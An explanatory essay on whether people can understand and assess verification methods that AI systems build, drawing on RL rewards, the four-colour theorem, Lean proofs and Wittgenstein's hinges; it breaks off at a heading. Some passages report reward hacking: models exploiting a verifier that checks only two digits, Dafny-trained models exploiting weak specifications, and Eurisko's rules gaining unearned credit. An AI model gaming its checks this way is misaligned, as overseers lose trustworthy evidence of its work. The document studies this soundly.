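# Can people still understand and assess verification methods built by AI?

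## What a verification method is and how much of one an AI can build

Verification means checking whether a result is good enough to accept. Teachers mark exams, referees read proofs before a journal publishes them, and programmers test new code. Machines have long done some of this checking, but until recently people wrote the rules the machines applied. AI systems now write some of those rules too. They draft criteria for marking other models' answers, tests for new code, and, in mathematics, definitions and even proof-checking software. It is therefore an open question whether people can still understand the methods they use to accept AI results, and what they could rely on if they didn't.

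In this report, a *standard* is what a result must satisfy to be accepted. A *verification method* is a standard together with a procedure for checking whether a result meets it. The *verifier* is the person, program or model that carries out the procedure. The *assessor* is the person who decides whether to accept a result or the verification method itself.

A hospital might use a language model to write short summaries of drug interactions, such as what can happen when a patient on the blood thinner warfarin also takes ibuprofen. *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, a human-written standard for such texts, lists ten core elements, including the drugs involved, the clinical consequences (for warfarin and ibuprofen-type painkillers, a higher risk of bleeding), the seriousness, the mechanism, the recommended action and the evidence. The setting is realistic.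 In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on intensive-care patients' prescriptions, using a commercial interaction checker as the reference.

If the hospital turns the ten elements into a checklist, the checklist is the standard. The person or software that compares each summary with it is the verifier. The chief pharmacist, who decides whether the summaries go out to the wards, is the assessor. In a small pharmacy one person does both jobs, but they are separate when software does the verifying. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that they would stay separate even if AI verification were perfect, because high-stakes work needs a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use.

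### How a verdict becomes a reward

A verifier's verdicts can be used to train the model whose outputs it checks, as well as to sort good results from bad ones. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and receives a number called the reward, and training changes the model slightly to make high-reward outputs more likely. When an automatic check produces the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a rule-based verifier scores each output against a reference solution and training raises the expected score. The simplest reward, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) sets it out, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. In one common procedure, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's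 average more likely. Where no single answer is right, a judge model can mark the output against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a verifier that returns 1 or 0 for each criterion. The trainer then combines these verdicts into one reward, with positive weights for features the rubric's author wants and negative weights for unwanted ones.

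Training of this kind can only reward what the verifier detects. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the correct answer was a string of twelve digits but the verifier checked only the last two, so a response with the right ending and a wrong beginning received the same reward as a correct one. This problem also occurs with less artificial checks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software checks a program against a formal statement of what it should do. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the models were exploiting weak formal statements instead of solving the intended problem. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* finds that training tolerates erroneous rewards, though it does not establish which errors are harmless. According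 to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training against automatic checks is now the dominant method for the later stages of a model's training. Whoever writes a standard may therefore also be shaping the next model.

### Why AI systems get this work

Richard Sutton made an early argument for letting machines check themselves in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). His "Verification Principle" states that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. If people must find and correct every error, Sutton wrote, the system can never outgrow what people can monitor and understand. Early chess programs used rules that programmers had written for each kind of position, and as the rules multiplied they interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. Programs that searched ahead prevailed because the search itself showed whether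 a move led to a good position. Large databases of hand-entered facts had the same weakness as the rule-based chess programs.

Sutton's examples also show that a program can verify at one level while taking another as given. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, checked its moves by search but scored the resulting positions with a function that people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring function, but it still relied on people's definition of success, the rules that determine who wins. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) goes further, arguing that an agent cannot discover strategies that a human expert undervalues if the expert decides in advance whether each action is good. It recommends rewards that come from the environment.

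A more commercial reason comes from Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks are far easier to check than to do: a sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Others run the opposite way, since anyone can propose a diet in a sentence and it would take years to find out whether it helps. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

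- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked, instead of merely passing or failing.

This is thin evidence for a law. Wei points out that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, but also that a benchmark that was hard to verify would have struggled to become popular, so the sample is biased towards the conclusion. The practical half of the claim needs much less support. Anyone who can check solutions automatically can build a training environment, and Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can make a slow-to-check task quick to check. Developers therefore have a reason to want many more verifiers than they have. *AutoGym* (2026) says that practice environments for AI agents are expensive to build and now hold back progress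 more than the learning algorithm does, so it generates them automatically.

The remaining reason is a shortage of people to do the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases its model of the economy on two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the output depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. As a result, the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check widens.

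Software firms already show something like this. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that successive generations of AI tools had raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, traced the gap to code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into use. According to the November version of their paper, as summarised by Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, firms that adopted coding agents produced 44% more lines of code, but the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Most of the firms had bought AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. In 82.8% of cases the reviewer already knew that part of the code, which new hires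 would take time to learn. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

Research has the same problem and less money to spend on it. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calculates that if each researcher produces *k* times as many papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, the checking time for each paper falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was. Authors have begun to use AI for some of the checking. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Catalini and colleagues call using AI to verify AI a tempting shortcut. They worry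 that two systems with the same blind spots will agree with each other and produce false confidence.

### Four degrees of authorship

"AI verification" covers very different amounts of AI involvement. At the lowest level, the AI applies a standard set by people. In the hospital, for example, the pharmacists keep their ten-element checklist, and a language model reads each summary and marks every element as present or missing. The model may mark badly, but the chief pharmacist can check by marking fifty summaries by hand and comparing the results.

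At the second degree, the AI builds the tool that applies the standard. It now writes a program that extracts the drug names, looks them up in an official list, and rejects any summary without a recommended action or a source. The checklist is still the hospital's, but in writing the program the AI has to decide questions the checklist left open, such as what counts as evidence. If the program accepts any sentence that names a medical journal, it will pass a summary that cites an irrelevant article. The chief pharmacist will learn of that decision only by reading the code or by coming across a bad case.

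Developers already work this way when they make training material for AI agents. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model rewrites the task, the supporting files, a reference solution, the tests and the computing environment together. A task enters the training pool only if its reference solution earns full reward under the generated tests. This removes tasks that do not run or that contradict themselves, but it cannot show that the tests capture what a person would have wanted, because the same model wrote both the solution and the tests. The boundary is also not sharp, since a model that writes the task along with the tests has in effect written part of the standard.

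At the third degree, the AI writes the standard using human concepts. Suppose the model reads several years of summaries and incident reports and proposes a new checklist. Each summary must now include a safer painkiller, how soon to repeat the blood test, and whether poor kidney function raises the risk. A pharmacist understands every line, but the hospital no longer chooses the items or supplies the reasons for choosing them, such as why blood tests count double or why the mechanism of the interaction was dropped. Language models already write rubrics like this for marking other models' answers.

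At the fourth degree, the AI forms the concepts used to state the standard. The hospital gives the model its old summaries with records of what happened to the patients, and the model sorts the summaries into forty categories that predict harm. Some categories match familiar faults, such as a missing dose. Others cut across drug class, word order and length in ways no pharmacist has a name for. A new summary gets a score based on the categories it falls into, and the chief pharmacist sees "0.83, category 17". The model could attach a label like "clarity of risk", but somebody would have to check whether the label fits.

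These degrees measure how much of the method the AI wrote, not how good the method is or how hard it is to read. A pharmacist who could quickly understand a new six-item checklist may be unable to follow a checking program of ten thousand lines.

### The verifier gap

Why would anyone want an AI to form its own categories for judging? Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, give a reason that has nothing to do with saving labour. They argue that the great advances in science came from new concepts, such as entropy or the gene, and that present AI systems mostly search for answers within concepts that people have supplied. They offer a test for when a new concept earns its place. Suppose a system has a fixed budget for searching. For each task $f$, let $s(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution it can find within that budget before it has the new concept, and $s'(f)$ the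 length once it has the concept. A length counts as infinite if the system finds no solution. If describing the concept itself takes length $c$, then over a family of tasks $F$ the concept pays for itself if

$$c + \sum_{f \in F} s'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} s(f),$$

that is, if the cost of describing the concept plus the new solutions comes to less than the old solutions did. Cao and Yang also require that some tasks which were out of reach come within reach. (Read literally, this second condition makes the right-hand side infinite, so the comparison of lengths is informative only for tasks that the system could already solve.)

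The test presupposes a known family of tasks. Without one, there can be a "verifier gap", which is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when none of the system's existing criteria can show its value. Cao and Yang distinguish this from delay. The hospital may have to wait a year to learn whether better summaries reduce bleeding, but it knows what outcome to look for. With a new concept, the tasks that would prove its worth may not be expressible until people or machines have begun to use it. For example, the ten-element checklist has no item for category 17, so a summary that handles that category well scores no higher, however much the category matters to patients.

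Their proposal is "self-extending evaluation", in which the verification method changes along with the concepts it is used to assess. When the system writes new code, it also writes tests for it. When it invents a scientific hypothesis, it designs intermediate experiments. When it invents a concept, it looks for later cases that would show whether the concept holds beyond the examples that suggested it. In the hospital example, the model that formed category 17 would also devise a test of it, perhaps by checking whether the category predicts harm for drug pairs that weren't used to form it.

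Cao and Yang rate existing systems on a scale from L0 to L3 and find none at L3. AlphaEvolve, Google's program for discovering algorithms, improves its candidates in a loop, but people choose the evaluator, which stays fixed. Systems that learn reusable abstractions, or that propose and run research projects, still depend on outside benchmarks and objectives. The Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026 is a partial exception because it evolves its evaluators alongside its agents. L3 requires more than the fourth degree of authorship does, since an L3 system would also decide for itself which problems to pursue and when to revise its criteria. A scoring model could use unfamiliar categories without coming close to L3.

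A similar approach caused problems in Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s. Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb, including those that judged what was worth pursuing, and some rules survived by gaining credit in ways that did not reflect their usefulness. Cao and Yang accept that a system that revises its evaluators may drift from its original aims, and that the feature that would make it inventive would also make it hard to constrain. They call for human oversight and outside validation from the start, but say that how to design such limits is still an open problem.

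### The worry as an argument

Put together, these developments suggest an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems will build more of the standards by which people accept AI results.
2. Those standards can rest on beliefs or concepts that people do not share.
3. People then cannot tell what a pass means or whether the standard is sound.
4. People have no other adequate ground for judging the results.

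Therefore some results will be beyond human assessment.

Premise 1 is a forecast about the two higher degrees of authorship, where the AI writes the standard itself. Premise 2 is a claim about what is possible. Category 17 illustrates the part about concepts. The part about beliefs would cover a standard whose words are all familiar but which makes sense only to someone with different background assumptions. Premise 3 joins two failures that could occur separately. The chief pharmacist might know exactly what a high score means and still not know whether it is a good reason to trust a summary. Premise 4 rules out the ways around an opaque standard, such as the method's past record, a second check that works differently, or confidence in the system that built it.

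Premise 2 is only that standards *can* rest on unshared beliefs or concepts, but the conclusion is that some results *will* be out of reach. For the conclusion to follow, the argument needs the added premise that AI systems will build at least some standards of this kind and that people will have no standard of their own that would settle the same results.

"Beyond human assessment" also means that more time and staff would not make assessment possible. The argument concerns a chief pharmacist who has all the time and staff she could ask for and still has no good reason to accept or reject the summary. The software firms and journals described above, by contrast, are short of qualified reviewers' time, and more reviewers or faster review would help them.

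## Four things it can mean to understand a verification method

Premise 3 of the worry is that people cannot tell what a pass means or whether the standard behind it is sound. A chief pharmacist who complains that she doesn't understand a checking program could mean either of those things. She could also mean that she can't trace how the program works, or that it gives a different answer each time she runs it. These complaints have different remedies, so it helps to have a word for what is missing in each case. A verification method is

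- *repeatable* if the assessor can run the check again and get the same verdict;
- *followable* if the assessor can go through the steps and see that each is right;
- *readable* if the assessor can say what a pass means;
- *justifiable* if the assessor can say why a pass is a good reason to accept the result.

A method can have any of these properties without the next one on the list. A trained neural network, for example, is a check that anyone can repeat but nobody can follow. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that anybody with a computer can now train a network to tell cats from dogs. The program multiplies a long series of matrices and returns a number, but no one can look at the matrices and explain what distinguishes cats from dogs. The hospital's scoring model is similar. With its settings fixed, it gives the same summary 0.83 every time, but the pharmacist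 still doesn't know how the model arrived at that number.

A method can be followable without being readable. Suppose the checker is a one-page recipe: count the words between the first drug name and the first verb, add seven for every number, subtract one for every comma, and pass any summary that scores above forty. A clerk could do this by hand and confirm each sum, but nobody could say what was better about a summary that passed.

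A version of this problem occurs in formal mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proofs. *Prove2Me* (2026) notes that the kernel checks whether a proof fits its formal statement, but not whether the statement captures the intended meaning. An AI-written statement may leave out a condition or be true for trivial reasons. A reader could correctly verify every line of the proof and still misunderstand what it proves.

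A rule that every summary must cite an article from the past five years is easy to read, but it is less clear whether a recent citation is a good reason to trust advice about warfarin, an old and well-studied drug. Software engineers also find that understanding a check doesn't settle whether it is a good one. Keles (2026), who is optimistic about mathematical proofs that programs behave correctly, observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs. An engineer may know exactly which property a proof covers and still doubt that this property is the one that matters.

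People don't have to acquire these kinds of understanding in order, though. Most people who use a pregnancy test know what the line means and why it is good evidence, but couldn't describe the chemistry. Whether mathematicians could accept a result on similar terms became a serious question in 1976.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) explains how it worked. Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map. Every map must contain at least one local arrangement, or configuration, from a short list. Kempe tried to show that each is "reducible", meaning that one can remove a piece, colour the rest with four colours, and then swap colours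 until the missing piece fits back in. If every configuration on the list is reducible, the smallest five-colour map needs only four colours, which is a contradiction. The proof stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in the colour-swapping.

Kempe's plan still worked, but it needed a much longer list. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken got the list down to 1,482 configurations and used a computer to show that each one was reducible. They wrote that nobody could check the proof without a computer. Some mathematicians worried that a power surge might have made the computer skip the one configuration that wasn't reducible. Appel later recalled that the audience at an early talk split by age. People over forty would not believe a proof by computer, and people under forty would not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation.

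In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned the unease into an argument, which Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. On the traditional view, proofs are convincing, surveyable (a person can take them in) and formalisable (they can be written out formally). Tymoczko granted that Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and formalisable, but he argued that it was not surveyable, because no one could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime. People had to trust the machine instead, and that trust rested on empirical facts about hardware and programming. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical proposition that people knew from experience instead of by reason alone, and that the concept of proof had to change to include it.

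Some replied that long human proofs are no better. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine does it, so the computer had introduced nothing new. Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's complicated argument doesn't become a new kind of proof because I can't follow it. E. R. Swart pointed out that proofs by cases range from those that people can do in their heads to those that need a computer, with no obvious place to draw a line. Kempe's proof is good evidence for this side, since it was short enough for any expert to follow and it was wrong.

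Others replied that people can understand a program even if they can't retrace everything it does. Appel suggested in 1984 that most mathematicians who knew some computing would be satisfied with a copy of the program, a way to check the inputs, and output showing that it had run to the end. Anyone still worried could write their own program, and Appel called the result an "easily replicable proof".

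Tyler Burge later extended the point, as Duede and Davey explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Mathematicians who remember proving a lemma rely on the reasoning they remember without first testing their memory, unless they have some reason to doubt it. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it did what they would have done by hand, but faster and without getting tired. The tests they ran on the computer helped establish that it was doing their reasoning, but the reasoning was the ground for believing the theorem.

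The word "surveyable" was part of the trouble. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko sometimes used it for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. They borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between a locally surveyable proof, in which someone can check each step, and a globally surveyable one, in which someone can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The computer proof lacked only local surveyability. In the terms used here, it was repeatable, readable and justifiable, but no person could follow the long run of calculations in the middle.

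That failure is narrower than the controversy suggested, and mathematicians still accepted the theorem. In 1997 they immediately accepted a simpler computer proof with 633 configurations. Georges Gonthier later put that proof into a formal language for a proof checker, as *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) reports. Carsten Thomassen, a graph theorist who worked on the latest computer proof, is still dissatisfied for a different reason. He wants a proof that doesn't use a computer and shows why four colours suffice.

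### Epistemic opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time *t* if X does not know, at *t*, all of its epistemically relevant elements. In a proof, these would be the steps that help to justify the theorem. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements. Computer simulations are Humphreys's main example, because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

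If a process is opaque in this sense, people can't follow it, but that alone doesn't stop them from understanding it in other ways. For example, a weather forecaster can rerun a simulation, say what an 80% chance of rain means, and point to how often such forecasts have come true.

The definition is also strict, since a single unknown relevant step makes a process opaque. Appel and Haken's calculations and a neural network trained to recognise four-colourable maps are therefore both opaque, although an assessor is in a much better position with Appel and Haken's program. Duede and Davey explain why using Kathleen Creel's finer distinctions. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know and understand the rules it follows, and structurally transparent if they can see how its code carries out those rules. Appel and Haken's program was both. The network is neither, so an assessor could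 rely only on its track record, even if it had been right about every earlier map.

When a method is opaque, its verdicts can also be hard to read. Humphreys notes that in some simulations of many interacting agents, large-scale patterns appear that scientists have to introduce new descriptions for. If a verifier stated its verdicts in terms of such a pattern, people who could not follow the process might not know what the verdicts were about either. Category 17 in the hospital's scoring model would be an example.

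### Reasons of one's own, or somebody's word

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that it matters a great deal whether anyone can follow a proof. Their essay was prompted by the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no human-readable paper. De Toffoli and Duede hold that proofs have done their job because people could grasp and share them. In their view, a proof gives "non-testimonial reasons" to believe a theorem because a mathematician can, in principle, check it without taking anyone's word.

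They admit that mathematicians use tools from other fields on trust, and that published proofs have gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation of why such proofs work anyway is that someone could turn them into formal ones, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think that now that AI produces formal proofs in bulk, mathematicians may want an ideal that puts intelligibility first. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value.

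Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a more personal objection. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman admits to believing claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and would not claim to *know* that OpenAI's recent results are true before studying them and becoming convinced. Friedman draws on Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives way only when compelled. Lean automates the sceptic's role, which Friedman finds an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubt. Someone who relies on a certificate gets the conclusion but misses the experience of becoming convinced, which an example from David Bessis illustrates. If you try to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points, your failure convinces you that no such line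 exists.

In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the software engineer behind sunshowers (2026) makes a strong case for the other side, in reply to a joke that nobody can check the Riemann proof. If a formal system is sound and the software implements it correctly, then whatever the software accepts is true (given the axioms), whether or not anyone understands it. No checker can verify itself, so we always have to trust some part of the software. But Lean's community has built several different kernels, and they would be very unlikely to all accept the same false proof. Someone must still make sure that the formal statement is the right one, but then anyone can download the code and run the check. The post accepts a distinction between a *proof*, which people can comprehend, and a *certificate*, which a machine can verify, and insists only that a certificate is enough to establish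 truth.

Duede and Davey reach a similar conclusion by extending Burge's argument. Suppose an AI that nobody understands writes a proof that is too long for anyone to read but proceeds in small logical steps. A proof checker can go through it as a person would, so at any moment someone could say which inference it was checking and by which rule. People who understand the checker can rely on it as they rely on their own memory, and its report that the proof is correct gives them knowledge of the theorem. If the AI only reports having a proof and cannot produce one, they have only its track record to rely on.

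Duede is a co-author of both this argument and the essay with De Toffoli. The two are compatible, because a person can know that a theorem is true and still lack what mathematicians want from a proof. Mathematicians also differ in how much they want it. Thomas Hales writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation.

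Friedman's charge seems right about most people and wrong about some, because a checker's transparency depends on who is using it. A mathematician who has studied the kernel's rules, read the formal statement with its definitions, and run the check at home is taking very little on authority. Someone who has only read in the news that Lean accepted the proof is in the same position as someone who hears that a famous professor has checked it.

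### When a verifier gives its reasons

A kernel only accepts or rejects, while a language model used as a judge can also write a paragraph about why it gave a mark. That explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict, so it can make the method seem easier to understand than it is. Suppose the judge fails a drug summary and writes that the summary leaves out the risk of bleeding. The pharmacist understands the sentence, and it may be true of the summary, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the fail. Duede and Davey point out more generally that a language model's output can be intelligible while the process behind it stays opaque. Crooked Timber (2026) remarks that many of our own brain processes are likewise inaccessible to us, even though we can track what goes in and what comes out.

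Whether this matters depends on what the pharmacist wants to know. If she is deciding about this one summary, she can look for the bleeding risk herself and check the stated reason without knowing how the judge reached its verdict, just as she could check a proof without knowing how someone found it. If she wants to know whether the judge will catch the next summary that leaves out bleeding, the stated reason has to be the one that produced the verdict. She can test that by adding a sentence about bleeding, changing nothing else, and running the judge again. If the summary still fails, the omission was at most part of the reason for the verdict. She would learn more from repeating this test on twenty summaries than from reading twenty well-written explanations.

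### Who has to understand

Humphreys's definition is relative to an agent and a time, and so are all four senses of understanding. Readers bring different knowledge with them. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that a proof is easier to comprehend the shorter it is relative to a shared library of definitions and results. For example, a proof can use the word "group" without explanation if the reader knows what a group is, but other readers would need several pages of background. A reader's understanding can also change over time. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs tend to rebuild results from foundations where a person would cite a known shortcut, and that mathematicians who recognise this habit can anticipate it.

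Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people who face it. If this is right, a verification method that is opaque to one assessor may be just as opaque to a better-trained one.

An expert's understanding helps other people only as far as the expert can pass it on or answer their questions. The chief pharmacist can do this for her ten-element checklist. Burge's hard case is a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone else to follow. The genius understands the proof, but everyone else has only a track record to go on, which in Duede and Davey's view may justify belief but does not amount to mathematical knowledge.

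A more demanding answer is that a community must come to understand the method, given years to study it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) take a similar view of proofs in general. The four-colour theorem is a difficult case for this answer, because graph theorists have had fifty years and still cannot follow a complete proof by hand. The proof in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Thorup and five colleagues, 2026) uses 8,202 configurations, far more than earlier proofs. Yet mathematicians do seem to understand how the theorem was settled, since they can say what it means and why checking the configurations proves it. They have also learned a good deal from the work. The new proof yields a method that colours a map of $n$ regions in about $n \log n$ steps, where the 1997 method took about $n^2$. A community can reasonably require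 that the method be readable and justifiable, with the long calculations left to machines that people understand.

One possible standard is that any competent person should be able to understand the method. In a thought experiment, Terence Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking a cancer treatment from an AI if it had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial (a large test on patients), but no human understood how the AI had found it. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) reports critics' reply that of course a patient with advanced cancer would welcome it. The patient's doctor could welcome it too, because any competent oncologist can say what the trial measured and why a good result is a reason to use the drug. Few could explain the formal certificate in the same way. The trial therefore meets the standard and the certificate probably doesn't,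 but doctors could reasonably act on the trial alone.

Which meaning of "understand" is right therefore depends on the decision. A hospital that must act this week needs a method that its own chief pharmacist can read and justify, and it doesn't help her that specialists might work it out by 2035. The worry's conclusion is about people who have all the time and staff they could ask for, so it requires a standard of understanding that the whole community could not meet.

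## Whether a verifier can belong to a different system of belief

More time would not help if people and an AI verifier disagreed about what counts as evidence. Premise 2 of the worry covers this case as well as unfamiliar concepts. Philosophers were arguing about such differences long before language models existed. Much of the argument goes back to notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the last year and a half of his life. They appeared in 1969 as *On Certainty*, which P. M. S. Hacker re-edited in 2025.

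### Hinges

The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics by pointing to things he was certain of, such as that he had two hands. Nobody seriously doubts these things, but Wittgenstein noticed that nobody has investigated them either. To test one belief, we have to rely on other beliefs that we are not testing at the time, so all testing takes place within a system of beliefs.

Coliva illustrates this with fossils in *Wittgenstein and Social Epistemology*. Geologists can use fossils to help work out the age of the Earth only because they take for granted that the Earth has existed for a very long time. If the Earth had come into existence last week with the fossils already in it, they would look the same. Wittgenstein compared a belief like this to a hinge, which must stay in place for the door to turn.

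A geologist who doubted the hinge couldn't settle the matter by digging up more fossils, because a fossil is evidence of an old Earth only for someone who already accepts that the Earth is old. The hospital's pharmacists rely on hinges too. They learn from past patients that warfarin and ibuprofen together cause bleeding, and they warn the next patient because they take for granted that drugs will act on bodies next month much as they did last month. No drug trial can test that assumption, because anyone who applies a trial's result to later patients is relying on it.

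It is less clear what kind of certainty a hinge has. Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, treats this as the crucial issue and quotes Wittgenstein on whether our parents and grandparents could be wrong that the Earth existed a hundred years ago. In the passage, someone replies that this is nonsense because all those people can't be wrong, and Wittgenstein asks whether that is an argument or just a refusal to consider the idea.

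Hinges can also change. Wittgenstein pictured them as the bed of a river, part hard rock and part sand that the water slowly moves. "The Earth is flat" was once a hinge, and his example, "Nobody has ever been on the Moon", stopped being one about twenty years after he wrote it. He added that people may test a proposition at one time and use it as a rule for testing at another. According to Coliva, people mostly acquire their hinges by growing up in a community. Someone from a different community might therefore have different ones.

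### The poison oracle

The standard example of such a community is the Azande of central Africa. *Witchcraft* (Evans-Pritchard, 1935) draws on the twenty months he lived among them. When someone fell ill, the family would ask an oracle whether a particular neighbour's witchcraft was the cause. The most important oracle was a poison called benge, which was given to a fowl, and the answer depended on whether the fowl died. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes a 1927 photograph in which one man holds a fowl's beak and pours in the poison while another puts questions to it.

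The oracle might answer yes with one fowl and no with the next, or clear a neighbour who later turns out to be guilty. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's report that the Azande saw as well as he did that such failures needed explaining. They had explanations ready, for example that witchcraft had spoiled the poison or that somebody had broken a taboo. A failure therefore confirmed the presence of witchcraft and never led anyone to ask whether oracles worked at all. A family that doubted a verdict could appeal, but *Spiders In and Out of Court* points out that the final appeal was to the king's oracle, also a benge oracle. An appeal could therefore correct a badly run session but not reveal a fault that every benge oracle shared.

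Other practices supported the belief in the same way. When a man died, his relatives made magic to avenge him, and when somebody else in the neighbourhood died, the oracles declared that the magic had worked. Evans-Pritchard thought arguing against witchcraft was useless, partly because the belief was coherent and partly because people had to act on it every day.

The Azande recognized ordinary physical causes, though. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), Evans-Pritchard describes an old granary collapsing on people resting in its shade. The Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports and that the people had gone there to escape the heat. They also wanted to know why the granary fell just when those people were under it, and they attributed this to witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard considered it a coincidence with no further explanation.

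Peter Winch, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that Evans-Pritchard had been wrong to assume that the European was right about witchcraft and the Zande wrong. Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch* sets out the argument. Evans-Pritchard had noticed that Zande beliefs about how witchcraft is inherited seemed to lead to a contradiction, which did not trouble the Azande. Winch replied that a European who presses the beliefs to a contradiction has misunderstood them, because they are not a theory for explaining and predicting events. The rites may express an attitude to misfortune and give people a way to go on living with neighbours they resent. Winch still held that people must be able to check their ideas against something independent, and that any form of reasoning must be consistent, but he thought we can learn what counts as consistent only from the life in which the reasoning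 takes place.

Winch was arguing against Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that explaining why some societies treat certain criteria as rational begins with the fact that those criteria are rational. A later reply in the journal *Philosophy*, also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, accepts that Zande magic need not be a primitive kind of science. It objects that this shows only that the practices *may* contain a genuine concept of reality, and that we still have to examine them to see whether they make sense. French (2011) disagrees with Winch on different grounds, arguing in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* that Zande beliefs about witchcraft resemble the theoretical beliefs of Western science, which also tolerates some inconsistency.

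Later fieldwork on a different people, the Mambila, who divine with spiders, gives some support to Winch's point about context. *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* reports that Mambila diviners treat contradictory answers as a sign that they have asked the wrong question and should explore other possibilities. An outsider who counted those contradictions as errors would misread the method. It is harder to defend the Zande oracle this way, because families also used it to find out who had killed a relative, and that question has a true or false answer.

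The belief behind benge seems to have outlasted the test itself. Markó found in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that benge had disappeared and that the Azande had adopted a neighbouring people's oracle, in which an operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the answer from where and how it falls.

Evans-Pritchard could assess the Azande poison oracle. He knew what a verdict meant and could watch every step, so the method was readable and followable for him. But it wasn't justifiable, because he had no reason to think that a poisoned fowl could identify a murderer, so he rejected it. People can likewise reject an AI verifier whose hinges (the beliefs it takes for granted) are strange to them, and they lose something by doing so only if the verifier is right more often than they are.

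### Disagreement among scientists

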